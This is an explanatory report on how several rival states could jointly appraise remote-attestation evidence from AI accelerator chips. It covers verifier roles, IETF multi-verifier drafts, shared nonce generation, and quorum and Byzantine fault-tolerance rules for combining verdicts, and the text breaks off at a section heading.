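# Appraisal of AI chip attestations by several states' verifiers

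## What appraising a chip attestation involves, and why several states would want a say

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence about its hardware and software. Cloud customers use it to check that a rented server is genuine before they send it private data. Recent AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, can also produce such evidence. People who design international agreements on AI are interested because a chip that can prove its identity and firmware to a customer might also be able to prove them to a foreign government.

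For rival states, most of the problem in appraising a chip's attestation is agreeing on who checks the evidence. Several governments, perhaps joined by a neutral body, could check the same evidence, which would count only if enough of them accepted it. No states are known to run such a scheme. The idea is an inference from the attestation that companies sell for AI chips and from researchers' proposals for groups of states to jointly control what chips may do.

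### One attestation from start to finish

The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023, RFC 9334) defines the roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by admitting a laptop to a network or releasing a decryption key. A treaty body that counts a chip as compliant would also be a relying party.

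The verifier also gets information from an endorser and a reference value provider. The manufacturer usually fills both roles. The endorser vouches that the device can measure itself and sign securely. The reference value provider publishes the measurements that good firmware should yield.

To check the state of an AI chip, a verifier sends it a nonce, which is a fresh random number. The chip has already measured its firmware during startup. Each layer of code takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next layer before running it, beginning with code in read-only memory that is hard to alter. The chip puts the nonce and the fingerprints into a report and signs it with a private key that stays inside the hardware.

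The verifier checks that the report contains the nonce it sent. If it does, the chip signed the report after receiving the nonce, so the report is not a replay of one made earlier, when the chip was in a better state. (The fingerprints may still be older than the signature, since the chip took them at start-up.) The signature must match the device's certificate, and a chain of certificates must connect that certificate to a manufacturer's key that the verifier already holds. The verifier also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain, and compares the fingerprints with the reference values for that version of the firmware. Finally, it applies its own policy, which can be stricter than the manufacturer's and might, for example, refuse a genuine chip with outdated firmware. The verifier then signs its result.

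Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips that gives most of these checks their own line: nonce matched, signature verified, certificates valid and unrevoked, driver and firmware versions matched, debugging disabled. A separate true-or-false value covers the whole batch. A relying party that reads only this value accepts the verifier's judgement in full, but it can also read the details and apply its own rules.

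For that second appraisal, the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues has the relying party treat the device as noncompliant until it receives an authentic result that satisfies the relying party's policy. A verifier that never answers therefore has the same effect on the chip as one that rejects it.

A pass today means that the chip is genuine and runs known firmware in an approved configuration, but it does not show what the chip has computed. Attesting the workload is harder, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as still at the research stage for AI accelerators.

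### Who appraises AI accelerators today

NVIDIA largely handles the appraisal of its own chips' attestations. It runs the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns "a signed pass or fail report", according to its current terms, last changed in September (NVIDIA 2026). The same terms cover two companion services, one that publishes reference values for firmware and drivers and another that reports whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown. NVIDIA therefore acts as endorser, reference value provider and verifier. It already uses NRAS in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring product that checks the integrity of a customer's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips daily or on demand.

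Customers who want to do the checking in-house still depend on NVIDIA. The company's *Integration Options* compares its remote service with a local verifier and with Trust Outpost, which customers run on their own premises. It describes the local verifier as having "zero network dependencies after setup", but the architecture in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still relies on the company's online services for reference values and certificate status. Trust Outpost keeps copies of the same data for sites cut off from the internet, and according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* a customer needs an agreement with the company to get it. The reference values are public, and the IETF wiki gives the address from which anyone can fetch them. A government could probably write its own verifier now, but it would still be comparing evidence with NVIDIA's reference values.

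Third-party services are less independent than they look. Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence from an Intel processor itself, but it forwards the evidence from the NVIDIA chip to NRAS and includes NVIDIA's signed answer in its own. If NRAS is down, Intel issues no result. Intel also offers a local option that avoids the live request but still takes its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. The customer receives signatures from two companies, but the judgment of the AI chip is NVIDIA's alone. Anyone counting verifiers in an international scheme would likewise have to check whether some of them are only passing on another's judgment.

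Cloud companies are also involved in attestation. In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) examined confidential virtual machines, which are rented machines that hardware is supposed to shield from the cloud company. They found that every major provider kept control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervened in the attestation. The study covers ordinary processors, but it is relevant to AI accelerators because in Intel's design the processor's protected environment establishes trust in the attached AI chip.

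### Why one verdict does not satisfy a rival

In a hypothetical example, a chip is in a data centre in State A, the host state. State B, A's rival, wants to know that the chip is what A declares it to be. Five verifiers could appraise the chip's attestation evidence, each run by a different party: A, B, A's ally C, B's ally D, and a neutral body, N.

If only the chipmaker appraises and its headquarters are in state A, state B has to believe that the company would report a violation by A's government, even under a legal order to keep quiet. If the headquarters were in B, A would worry that B could press the company to reject or revoke good chips. Ansari describes the real version of this problem, in which hardware enforcement gives control to a few chip-producing states, at present chiefly the United States, and importing states will resist that leverage. There is also a privacy concern, because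 NVIDIA may collect IP addresses and unique device identities through its attestation services. This is ordinary telemetry for a business, but for a state it could amount to a foreign company holding an inventory of its chips. In its guide, NVIDIA rates the remote service as the most secure of its three options, which makes sense for a customer who trusts NVIDIA, though a rival state would probably rank the options in the opposite order.

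Replacing the company with A's government makes matters worse. If A would sign "accept" whether or not its chip complied, then

P(A accepts | chip complies) = P(A accepts | chip does not comply),

and B learns nothing from the signature. A rejection by A of its own chip would be a different matter, because A has no obvious reason to invent one. The position of B is the mirror image. Its acceptance of a rival's chip is worth a good deal, but its rejection is worth little to others if B gains by obstructing A. Each rival's verdict is convincing mainly when it goes against that rival's interest, which is a fair argument for collecting verdicts from both and for adding some from states with less at stake.

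States may also distrust the evidence itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explains why a state might doubt the security features of another state's chips. It may not trust the companies that designed and made the chips, and the other state controls the building that houses them. The track record of such features is also "mixed at best", and individual researchers on small budgets have sometimes defeated the protections of leading companies. Adding verifiers does not solve this problem, because five honest verifiers can all accept the same well-forged report.

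### Three ways to give several states a say

In the loosest arrangement, each state appraises for itself and acts alone. If B's verifier rejects one of A's chips, B can lodge a protest or drop its own restraint, whatever C and N conclude. No state has to trust another's verdict, but there is also no common verdict, so states may disagree about whether the same chip is compliant. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, separate unilateral methods such as satellite imagery, which work without the other state's consent, from cooperative ones, in which that state actively demonstrates compliance. Attestation is cooperative, so even this loose arrangement requires A to let its chips respond to other states' verifiers.

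A quorum rule produces a common verdict by accepting the evidence once a fixed number of verifiers accept it, say three of the five. Nothing in the IETF vocabulary rules this out. Birkholz and colleagues allow several entities to fill one role together, and they define the relying party's policy as rules for using results from "the Verifiers", in the plural, so a quorum rule would fit into that policy. However, the relying party would lose one convenience of the architecture, which is needing to trust only a single signer.

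The remaining arrangement keeps that convenience by having N appraise on behalf of everyone. It needs the least machinery but requires every state to trust N. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body to which all major powers would give such authority. They instead propose FlexHEG, a processor that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and check that agreed rules were followed, replacing the trusted third party. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides verify, where neutrality would depend more on mutual inspection than on N's reputation. States could also combine the arrangements by giving N one of five votes, which would probably be easier to negotiate than giving it the only vote.

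### Judging evidence and approving rules

Most existing proposals for votes by several states concern what a chip may do, rather than whether a particular signed report is sound. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a "quorum of states" could set and update the rules that a FlexHEG processor enforces. Chips might have to install new firmware about every three months or stop working. Ansari groups several related ideas under multiparty cryptographic control, including large training runs that start only when every required party has signed, and operating licences that need approval from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. Baker and colleagues mention approval by multiple parties as a guard against abuse of enforcement powers.

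The cryptography for voting on rules also works for verdicts on evidence, because a scheme that requires signatures from k of n parties works the same way whatever the message is. Other parts of the voting process carry over less well. States can disagree about rules in good faith for years because they have different preferences, but a verdict on evidence concerns a fact. Honest verifiers with the same report, reference values and policy should reach the same answer, so a split is a sign that something has gone wrong. A quorum might vote on firmware four times a year, but it would have to judge evidence for every chip, possibly every day. If a vote on new rules fails, the old rules can stay in force, whereas a chip without enough verdicts remains unrecognised.

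Ansari lists four unsolved questions for multiparty control: key management, the choice of signatories, the delay that approval adds, and what to do when a signatory does not respond. An evidence quorum would raise all four, the last two far more often.

### How mature the technology is

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy uses published work to sort 20 hardware mechanisms into four grades, from currently deployable to speculative. It rates remote attestation built on commercial hardware "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering effort but no fundamental research. A version that withstands a state with physical possession of the chips "requires R&D", meaning that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Multiparty control gets the lowest grade, speculative, and has no prototype either. Ansari finds more broadly that the mechanisms most needed for treaty verification are also the least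 mature, and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

Ansari, drawing on a 2025 source, says that confidential computing on AI chips does not yet support work spread over several chips. Intel's documentation from June 2026 covers attestation of up to eight chips in one request, which is progress, but a frontier training run uses thousands.

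The harder problem is the strength of the adversary. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks that existing confidential computing, the commercial technology behind these attestations, is probably enough to begin verifying AI work of low to medium sensitivity. But industry did not design it to withstand the great powers, and Harack would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Ansari is somewhat less worried about physical attacks, because even a state cannot economically open and modify thousands of chips one by one. He considers a backdoor inserted at the factory more dangerous, because it affects a whole production run. On this view, the realistic standard is hardware that reveals tampering afterwards, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records.

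*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include on-chip verification, and seven call for on-site inspectors. Both measures apply only to chips already inside the control regime, and an undeclared chip sends no evidence to any verifier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding the chips outside the regime will fail first as dangerous capabilities come to need less computing power. They cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the remainder, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

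## How the same evidence reaches several verifiers

Somebody has to deliver the same evidence to all five verifiers before they can judge it, and that party may be able to withhold or alter it. The IETF group that defined the vocabulary of attestation is now working on systems with more than one verifier. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to connect the verifiers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the group can still change or drop. The IETF's list of the group's documents, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, shows a second version dated 30 October 2026.

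### Three patterns in the IETF draft

The May version of the draft starts with a machine built from different suppliers' parts. An AI server, for example, may combine one company's processor with another's accelerators. Each part measures and reports on itself, and the machine bundles these reports into what the draft calls composite evidence. A single verifier rarely holds the reference values for every part, and a supplier may not want to give its values or its appraisal policy to someone else's verifier, so the verifiers divide the parts among themselves.

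In the hierarchical pattern, the bundle goes to a lead verifier. The lead checks the bundle's signature, if there is one, and stops if it is invalid. Otherwise it splits the bundle and sends each component verifier the part that verifier can appraise. Each component verifier returns a signed partial result. The lead combines these, may apply its own policy, and issues an aggregated result. It also checks freshness for all the verifiers, and it must pass the nonce to the component verifiers and get it back so that the final result matches the original challenge.

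In the cascaded pattern, the verifiers form a chain. The first receives the whole bundle, checks its freshness and signature, and appraises the part it can. It then forwards the whole bundle and its partial result to the second, which does the same with another part. The last verifier assembles all the partial results and sends them back up the chain to the first, which delivers them. A hybrid combines the two patterns. For example, the second verifier in a chain can act as lead verifier for all the later ones.

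In each pattern, the relying party can get the result in two ways. Under the "passport" model, the machine sends its evidence to a verifier, gets the result back and shows it to the relying party. Under the "background-check" model, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which sends it to the verifier and gets the result back.

### Why the patterns do not suit rival states

If states A, B, C and D and the neutral body N used the hierarchical pattern, one of them might appraise the processor, another the AI chip and a third the network card. Only one of the five would then appraise the AI chip, and the other four would have to accept its appraisal.

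They would also have to trust the lead verifier. Deshpande and colleagues specify that the lead and the component verifiers fully trust each other. They acknowledge that a compromised lead could approve bad evidence or combine the results wrongly, which makes it "a single point of failure from a trust perspective", and they propose hardening the lead and making its work auditable. That may be enough inside a company, but neither A nor B would be likely to let the other take the role. Sometimes the machine also signs only the bundle, not its separate parts. The lead then signs each part before sending it on, and a component verifier has to trust the lead that the part came from the machine.

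A chain seems closer to what states need, since every verifier in it receives the whole bundle, and the states could change the rules so that each verifier appraised all of it. But D, near the end of the chain, would see B's decision before making its own, and any verifier could stop the process by not forwarding the evidence. Deshpande and colleagues list blocking and delay among the threats to this pattern, and they again assume that neighbouring verifiers fully trust each other. They also assume that attackers do not have the keys that sign evidence and results, but a government lying about a rival's chip would sign the false result with its own valid key.

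The draft is controversial even for ordinary commercial use. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, calls it a "disservice" to the community, because one broken verifier breaks the whole system and every verifier may see sensitive data. Nathanael Ritz (2026) replied on the group's mailing list that a single verifier often already contains several components that the relying party has to trust without seeing. He argued that splitting them up makes these dependencies visible and doesn't necessarily add any. Fontaine (2026), whose company runs a network of "verifiers of verifiers", considers the work important but agrees with Sardar that the concerns grow with every independent system.

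Sardar's security objection is sound when each verifier judges a different part of the evidence, because the relying party then needs every verifier to be honest. The objection is much weaker when all the verifiers judge the same evidence under a quorum rule, because the scheme can then tolerate some dishonest ones. The privacy objection is stronger in that case, since all five verifiers see all the evidence.

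The IETF patterns could still be useful inside each state's own verifier. B could run a lead verifier that sends the processor's and the accelerator's evidence to specialist verifiers, while A, C, D and N each ran their own lead verifier. This would help only if the five states did not all forward the accelerator's evidence to NVIDIA, as Intel's service does.

### Sending the whole report to everyone

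The alternative is parallel delivery, in which every verifier gets the complete signed report and appraises it independently. *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024), an earlier IETF draft that expired in April 2025, comes close to this. The relying party sends the chip one nonce, receives one report and forwards copies to several verifiers. Each verifier returns its own result, and the relying party combines the results, perhaps by majority vote. The draft doesn't specify how to combine them, and its security section is blank.

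Zhang and colleagues mainly want to avoid dependence on one verifier, which may be compromised or unreachable. They also explain that an attester could exploit the passport model by showing the relying party verifier A's acceptance and hiding verifier B's rejection. When the verifiers belong to different states, this is a good reason for them to send their results straight to the relying party. A quorum rule that counts only acceptances still gives some protection, because hiding rejections does not add acceptances. But the relying party would not learn about the rejections, and a rejection by an ally of the host state would be useful information.

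Some of the draft would have to change for use between states. It includes a "Verifier Manager", which recommends verifiers to the relying party and lowers the reputation of those whose results fall in the minority. A treaty could name the five verifiers instead, and it should probably not penalise one for disagreeing, since the lone dissenter may be the only honest one. Using the relying party as courier is also a weakness, because although it cannot alter a report the chip has signed, it can fail to forward the report to B. The chip's operator should therefore send the report to all five directly, with a copy to the relying party.

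### A nonce that no single party controls

With parallel delivery, each of the five verifiers could send its own nonce. The chip would then have to sign five reports, because the nonce is part of what it signs. Each verifier could be sure that its own report is fresh, but the five would be judging different evidence, and the chip's state could change between signatures. The extra work matters less with five verifiers than in the data centres Zhang and colleagues consider, where one device might face hundreds of verifiers and separate evidence for each "could be prohibitive".

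If the verifiers share one nonce, the chip only has to produce one report, but every verifier then depends on whoever picks the nonce. Suppose N picks it and someone at N leaks it to A a day early. While the chip is running approved firmware, A can have it sign the nonce and store the resulting report. Then A can load different firmware and hand over the stored report when the official challenge arrives. Sardar describes the same attack for the case where the attester generates its own nonce, and recommends that the nonce always come from outside.

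The verifiers can avoid this by generating the number together, through a procedure called commit-then-reveal. The example round below uses the five verifiers. H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse, and s is the round number.

1. Each verifier i picks a random 256-bit number rᵢ, keeps it secret, and sends the other four a signed commitment cᵢ = H(s, i, rᵢ). The commitment fixes the number without disclosing it.
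2. When all five commitments have arrived, each verifier reveals its number, and the others check it against the commitment.
3. Everyone computes R = H(s, r_A, r_B, r_C, r_D, r_N).
4. The chip with identity j receives its own nonce, Rⱼ = H(R, j), and signs it together with its measurements. The operator sends the report to all five verifiers.
5. Each verifier recomputes Rⱼ and refuses a report that has the wrong nonce or arrives after the deadline.

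Even if A, C, D and N all conspired, they could not know R until B revealed r_B. So B can be sure the chip signed its report after that moment, without trusting anyone else's number. One round also serves a whole data centre, since each chip's nonce comes from the same R.

For freshness alone, the verifiers could skip the commitments. If A saw the other four numbers before choosing its own, the hash would still prevent it from making R equal a value it had prepared in advance. (If the verifiers added their numbers instead, A could choose the total.) But A could try thousands of values for r_A and keep the one that gave the R it preferred. The commitments prevent this, which matters if the verifiers also use R to select which chips to inspect.

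The procedure has two remaining weaknesses. First, the last verifier to reveal its number learns R before the others and can then refuse to reveal. If the others start again, it has in effect vetoed an outcome it disliked. If they continue with four numbers, it has only chosen between two outcomes, which is probably less harmful. Second, A learns from the round that a challenge is coming. With enough time, A could restart a chip with approved firmware, answer, and switch back. Excluding A from the round would help a little, since a host state does not need protection from stale reports about its own chips, but C might warn A. A short deadline that runs from the first reveal is a better defence.

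### When verifiers receive different evidence

A shared nonce does not guarantee that every verifier receives the same report, because the operator can have a chip sign the same nonce twice. In a hypothetical case, four of the five verifiers must accept. A and C accept only firmware version 7, B and D accept only version 8, and N accepts either. A single report can get at most three acceptances, but the operator can have the chip sign under version 7, restart it with version 8 and have it sign again. The operator then sends each verifier a report with a version it accepts, and all five accept.

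The simplest remedy is for each verifier to include a hash of the report in its signed result. The relying party then adds up only acceptances with the same hash. In this case it would find three for one report and two for the other, and the chip would fail. The hashes are short and can be compared without disclosing the reports. If the verifiers then exchange the two reports, anyone can check that the same chip signed both. An operator might innocently request a new report after a dropped connection, so a second report is not always proof of cheating, and the rules would have to specify which report counts.

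A shared append-only log can settle that. The parties can add entries, but they cannot remove or alter any without detection, because each entry contains a hash of the one before. The operator would post the hash of its report to the log before sending the report out, and only the first hash posted for a nonce would count. Every verifier would check its copy of the report against that hash. Because the log keeps earlier entries, A could not later deny which report it had submitted in March. If one party runs the log, it could show B one version and D another, so the verifiers should compare the hash of the latest entry from time to time.

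A posted hash does not prove delivery, so if B claimed that the report never arrived, the others could not tell whether B or the operator was lying. Posting the encrypted report would mostly resolve such disputes, but it would leave a permanent copy that somebody may one day be able to decrypt.

Hashes and logs do not detect a relay attack, in which a machine passes its challenge to a compliant chip elsewhere and presents the answer as its own. All five verifiers would then receive the same fresh, genuine report about the wrong chip. Sardar reports that an analysis of attestation products already in use found a vulnerability of this type, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar proposes tying the evidence to the encrypted connection that carries it. This is awkward with five verifiers, because a single report would have to include a binding to each of five connections. States could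 instead address each challenge to a chip on an agreed register and check that the named chip signed the answer. They would still not know where the chip was, and they would need an identifier that stays the same between checks.

### What each recipient learns

Permanent identifiers are also among the most revealing parts of the evidence. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) considers a malicious verifier that uses attestation to extract information the device would not otherwise disclose, including measurements, stable identifiers and vendor details. One report on one chip may not reveal much, but if 10,000 chips report every day, each recipient can count them, see when new ones arrive, and notice when old ones fail or stop answering. An agreement that limits the number of chips would require A to disclose some of this anyway. It would not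 necessarily require A to disclose firmware versions, which B's intelligence services could use to identify chips with a known security hole.

Deshpande and colleagues suggest that using several verifiers can improve privacy, since no single one has to see the full evidence. That benefit disappears when all five verifiers appraise the whole report. They also recommend encrypting each copy for its intended recipient, which keeps outsiders from reading it, but the recipient can still read all of it. Verifiers would protect privacy more by requesting only the claims that the policy needs. A shared policy would have to list those claims in advance, or every verifier would add its own requests.

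Adding verifiers can make a false acceptance less likely, but it makes a leak more likely. Under a three-of-five rule, a false acceptance requires three bad verifiers, while a single one can leak the evidence. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These figures are invented, and rival governments would not be independent of one another, but the risk would still rise with each added verifier. For A, the worst outcome may be that its rival B sees the evidence, which B is entitled to do without any leak.

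### Checking the evidence at home

One way to reduce this burden is to share verdicts without sharing the evidence. *SRAS* (Tian, She and Li, 2024) describes such a scheme, designed at Intel for companies that want to compute together in the cloud. The companies cannot agree on one party to check everyone's software, and they do not want to show each other the details of their systems. The scheme relies on enclaves, which are areas of memory that the processor protects from the rest of the machine.

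The participants first negotiate a common policy, which lists the approved hardware, the platforms that are out of date and the software each participant may run. Every participant then starts its own copy of the same open-source checking program inside an enclave, attests that copy, and loads the policy. The copies then attest one another. Each includes a hash of the policy and of its own public key in its evidence, so the others can confirm that it is running the agreed program and policy, and they record its key. Each copy checks its owner's private software only after all the copies have approved one another. It then signs the result and sends it to the other participants, who accept it because their own copies have already verified the copy that signed it.

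In the prototype, the participants also exchanged and recorded these messages on a shared blockchain, much like the log described above. Tian and colleagues report that authentication took less than a second in total.

If the five verifiers used this scheme, A's chips would send their evidence only to a checking program inside State A. B would have helped to write the policy and could inspect the program's code, but it would receive only a signed verdict. This would expose much less confidential information, though the policy would still disclose which machines may run the checking program. B would also have to trust a processor in A's territory. Tian and colleagues assume that the enclave hardware is secure and exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. That assumption is reasonable between companies renting cloud servers, but it is the first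 thing rival states would dispute. Because every copy of the checking program runs the same code, all copies would share any bug.

The IETF group adopted a multi-verifier draft in 2026, and its May version divides a machine's parts among verifiers. It does not include voting on the same evidence or SRAS's arrangement of identical local checkers. Zhang, Labiod and Birkholz worked on both this draft and the 2024 draft about sending one report to many verifiers. Sardar's group told the mailing list in April that it was researching the security and privacy of multi-verifier systems, so there may be better designs soon.

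States could also combine the two approaches. All five verifiers would directly receive a narrow report with the chip's identity, the nonce and a fingerprint of its firmware, while a jointly approved program inside State A checked more sensitive records, such as what the chip had been used for. B would then have first-hand evidence that the chip was genuine, but would depend on hardware in A's possession to learn how the chip had been used, which B probably cares about more.

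## How many verifiers must accept

Once all five verifiers have the same report, the relying party needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. The arithmetic behind such rules comes mostly from the design of computers that must keep working when some parts fail. Applying it to governments that appraise AI chips is an inference, and the only deployed example below is a quorum for website security certificates.

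### The possible rules

Most rules require at least k of n verifiers to accept, and differ in the choice of k. With k = 1, a single acceptance is enough. A majority rule sets k at the smallest whole number above n/2, which is three for five verifiers. A supermajority rule requires a larger fraction, such as two-thirds, which rounds up to four of five. Unanimity sets k = n, so every verifier has a veto.

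Under weighted voting, some verifiers have more votes than others, and evidence is accepted if it gets enough votes. Suppose the rivals A and B have three votes each, and A's ally C, B's ally D and the neutral body N have one each, for a total of nine. If acceptance requires five votes, no verifier can block it alone. If it requires seven, A and B can each block it alone, but C, D and N cannot. A treaty can therefore give two states a veto through its voting rules, without an explicit veto clause.

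A bloc rule groups allied verifiers and requires at least one verifier from each group to accept. It can be combined with an ordinary threshold. In the example, A and C form one bloc, and B and D form the other.

### Forcing a verdict and blocking one

Suppose someone has captured f of the n verifiers. The captured verifiers can accept bad evidence that every honest verifier rejects. This yields f acceptances, so the evidence still fails if

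k ≥ f + 1.

They can also reject good evidence, or simply not answer. The n − f honest verifiers still accept it, which is enough if

k ≤ n − f.

A value of k can satisfy both conditions only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which means n ≥ 2f + 1. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the same total for machines that vote on the output of redundant components, because it takes f + 1 good components to outvote f faulty ones.

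With five verifiers, the scheme can withstand two captured ones only if k is three. If it has to withstand just one, k can be two, three or four.

If k of n verifiers must accept an attestation, it takes k verifiers to force an acceptance and n − k + 1 to block one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so a treaty that raises k makes forcing harder and blocking easier by the same amount. The only way to make both harder is to add verifiers.

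### Honest mistakes and outages

Honest verifiers can also make mistakes or go offline. In the table, each verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad evidence and is unavailable 2% of the time, independently of the others. Both figures are invented. With k = 3, for example, the chance that bad evidence passes is the chance that three, four or five verifiers make the mistake together:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001.

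| Rule | Verifiers needed to force acceptance | Verifiers needed to block it | Bad evidence passes | Honest evidence fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 20 | under 0.000001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00008% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 in 100 million | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 9.6% |

An offline verifier can't accept any chip, so the last column is easier to read as days on which no chip can pass. If each outage lasts exactly one day, a three-of-five rule stops the whole scheme for about one day every 35 years, a four-of-five rule for one or two days a year, and a unanimity rule for 35 days a year.

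If only mistakes and outages matter, requiring three of the five verifiers to accept looks best. Requiring four would make wrong acceptances, which are already rare, even rarer, but it would cause noticeable interruptions. The very small probabilities in the table also hold only if the verifiers fail independently, and they would be meaningless if all five used the same wrong reference value. A better reason to require four is concern that someone will capture three verifiers.

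### When the verifiers keep a shared record

The verifiers do not have to agree with each other to judge one signed report, because the relying party counts their acceptances. But if they also need a shared record that changes over time, such as a register of declared chips or the current appraisal policy, they must agree on which changes were made and in what order, over a network that can delay or lose messages. This usually requires at least 3f + 1 verifiers, where f is the number of faulty verifiers the system must tolerate.

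*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains where the number comes from. It describes an algorithm that keeps several copies of a computer service consistent even if some copies behave arbitrarily, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault. Applied to verifiers, the argument is as follows.

1. Up to f captured verifiers may never answer, so the group must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f.
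2. The silent ones may in fact be honest and slow. In that case, f of those that did answer may be captured.
3. This leaves n − 2f honest answers, which must outnumber the f captured ones. So n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

Suppose there are three verifiers and one is captured. The group has to proceed after two answers, and if one comes from the captured verifier, the result is a tie. A fourth verifier prevents this because the group can then wait for three answers, at least two of which are honest.

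Lecture slides from KAUST, a Saudi university, explain the same difficulty by noting that two majorities may share only a faulty member. Suppose A, C and N sign an entry that a certain chip has left the register, while B, D and N sign one that it is still there. If N is captured, it can sign both, giving each entry a majority of the five verifiers. Requiring four signatures prevents this, because any two groups of four share at least three members, at least two of them honest, and an honest verifier will not sign contradictory entries. More generally, any two groups of 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1 share at least one honest member, according to slides from the University of Washington.

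The five states and bodies could therefore require three votes for a verdict and four for a change to the register. Verdicts could then withstand two captured verifiers, but changes to the register could withstand only one. If a verdict depends on the register, the scheme as a whole can withstand only one, and withstanding two would require seven verifiers. The fifth verifier raises the number that verdicts can withstand from one to two, but it doesn't help with the register, where four verifiers can already withstand one captured member.

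A deadline for verdicts also raises the number of verifiers needed. If u honest verifiers miss the deadline and the f captured ones refuse to accept, only n − f − u acceptances arrive in time. The scheme then needs n ≥ 2f + u + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1 when u = f. A three-of-five rule can therefore tolerate one captured verifier and one late one, but not two captured and one late.

Castro and Liskov assume that nobody can delay honest participants indefinitely. A could not easily stop B from talking to D, but it might hold up reports from its own data centres for as long as it liked, and adding verifiers would not prevent this.

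### Two blocs and a neutral verifier

So far f has stood for captured verifiers, but a loyal ally can have the same effect. If C always votes with A, B faces two votes it cannot trust, even though nobody has broken into C's systems.

Suppose k verifiers must accept, and the only verifiers belong to two rival blocs of m each. To prevent either bloc from forcing an acceptance alone, k must be at least m + 1. To prevent either bloc from blocking one alone, k must be at most m. No k meets both conditions. For example, if A and C form one bloc and B and D the other, k = 2 lets A and C approve A's chips by themselves, and k = 3 lets B and D reject all of them.

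If t verifiers belong to neither bloc, k can be anything from m + 1 to m + t. One such verifier is therefore enough, but k must then be m + 1. In the five-verifier example, k is three and N decides whenever the blocs disagree. N would then have as much power over disputed chips as if it were the only verifier, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would ever trust one body that much. Three neutral bodies would share this power. With seven verifiers and a threshold of four, each bloc would need two of the three neutral bodies to force or block an acceptance.

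A bloc rule might require three acceptances, including at least one from each bloc. A and C then could not approve a chip without B or D, but B and D could together reject it. A plain four-of-five rule has the same two properties, because any four verifiers include someone from each bloc. The bloc rule copes better with outages, since B and D can stand in for each other. On the invented figures above, honest evidence would fail about 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.4% under four of five. However, the bloc rule makes B depend heavily on D, because A and C could get a bad chip accepted by capturing D alone, whereas under four of five they would also need N.

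### Whether the host state should vote

If A always accepts its own chips, a three-of-five rule requires only two of the other four verifiers to accept. If each has a 1% chance of accepting wrongly, the chance that at least two of the four do so is about 1 in 1,700, roughly 60 times the figure in the table.

Excluding the host state is the obvious remedy, and its effect depends on whether the threshold k changes. If k stays at three, the chance of a false acceptance falls to about 1 in 250,000, but any two of the four remaining voters can block, so B and D can together reject any chip in A's territory. If k drops to two, the result is the same as when A voted and always said yes. Excluding A is therefore not neutral, and A would have good reason to ask about the threshold before agreeing to be excluded.

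Arms control has a precedent for excluding states from a vote about themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article lets any member state request a challenge inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council decides within 12 hours to stop it, which it can do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the council's members, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. Because the threshold is a share of all members, excluding a council member has the same effect as counting its vote in favour of inspection.

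Chip verifiers could copy the exclusion of both sides. For a chip in A's territory, C, D and N would vote, and two acceptances would be enough. Neither ally alone could force or block a verdict, and the blocs would be symmetric again. But routine attestation has no requesting state, so the treaty would have to name in advance which rival loses its vote on A's chips. Excluding B would also discard its acceptance, which is probably the most convincing verdict on A's chip. B could still appraise the evidence and publish its result without a vote.

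The convention's default is harder to copy. Under the convention, scrutiny goes ahead unless a large majority of states blocks it, whereas an evidence quorum requires a large majority to grant recognition. A closer equivalent would let any single verifier demand a physical inspection of a chip unless most of the others object.

### Vetoes and votes in the FlexHEG proposal

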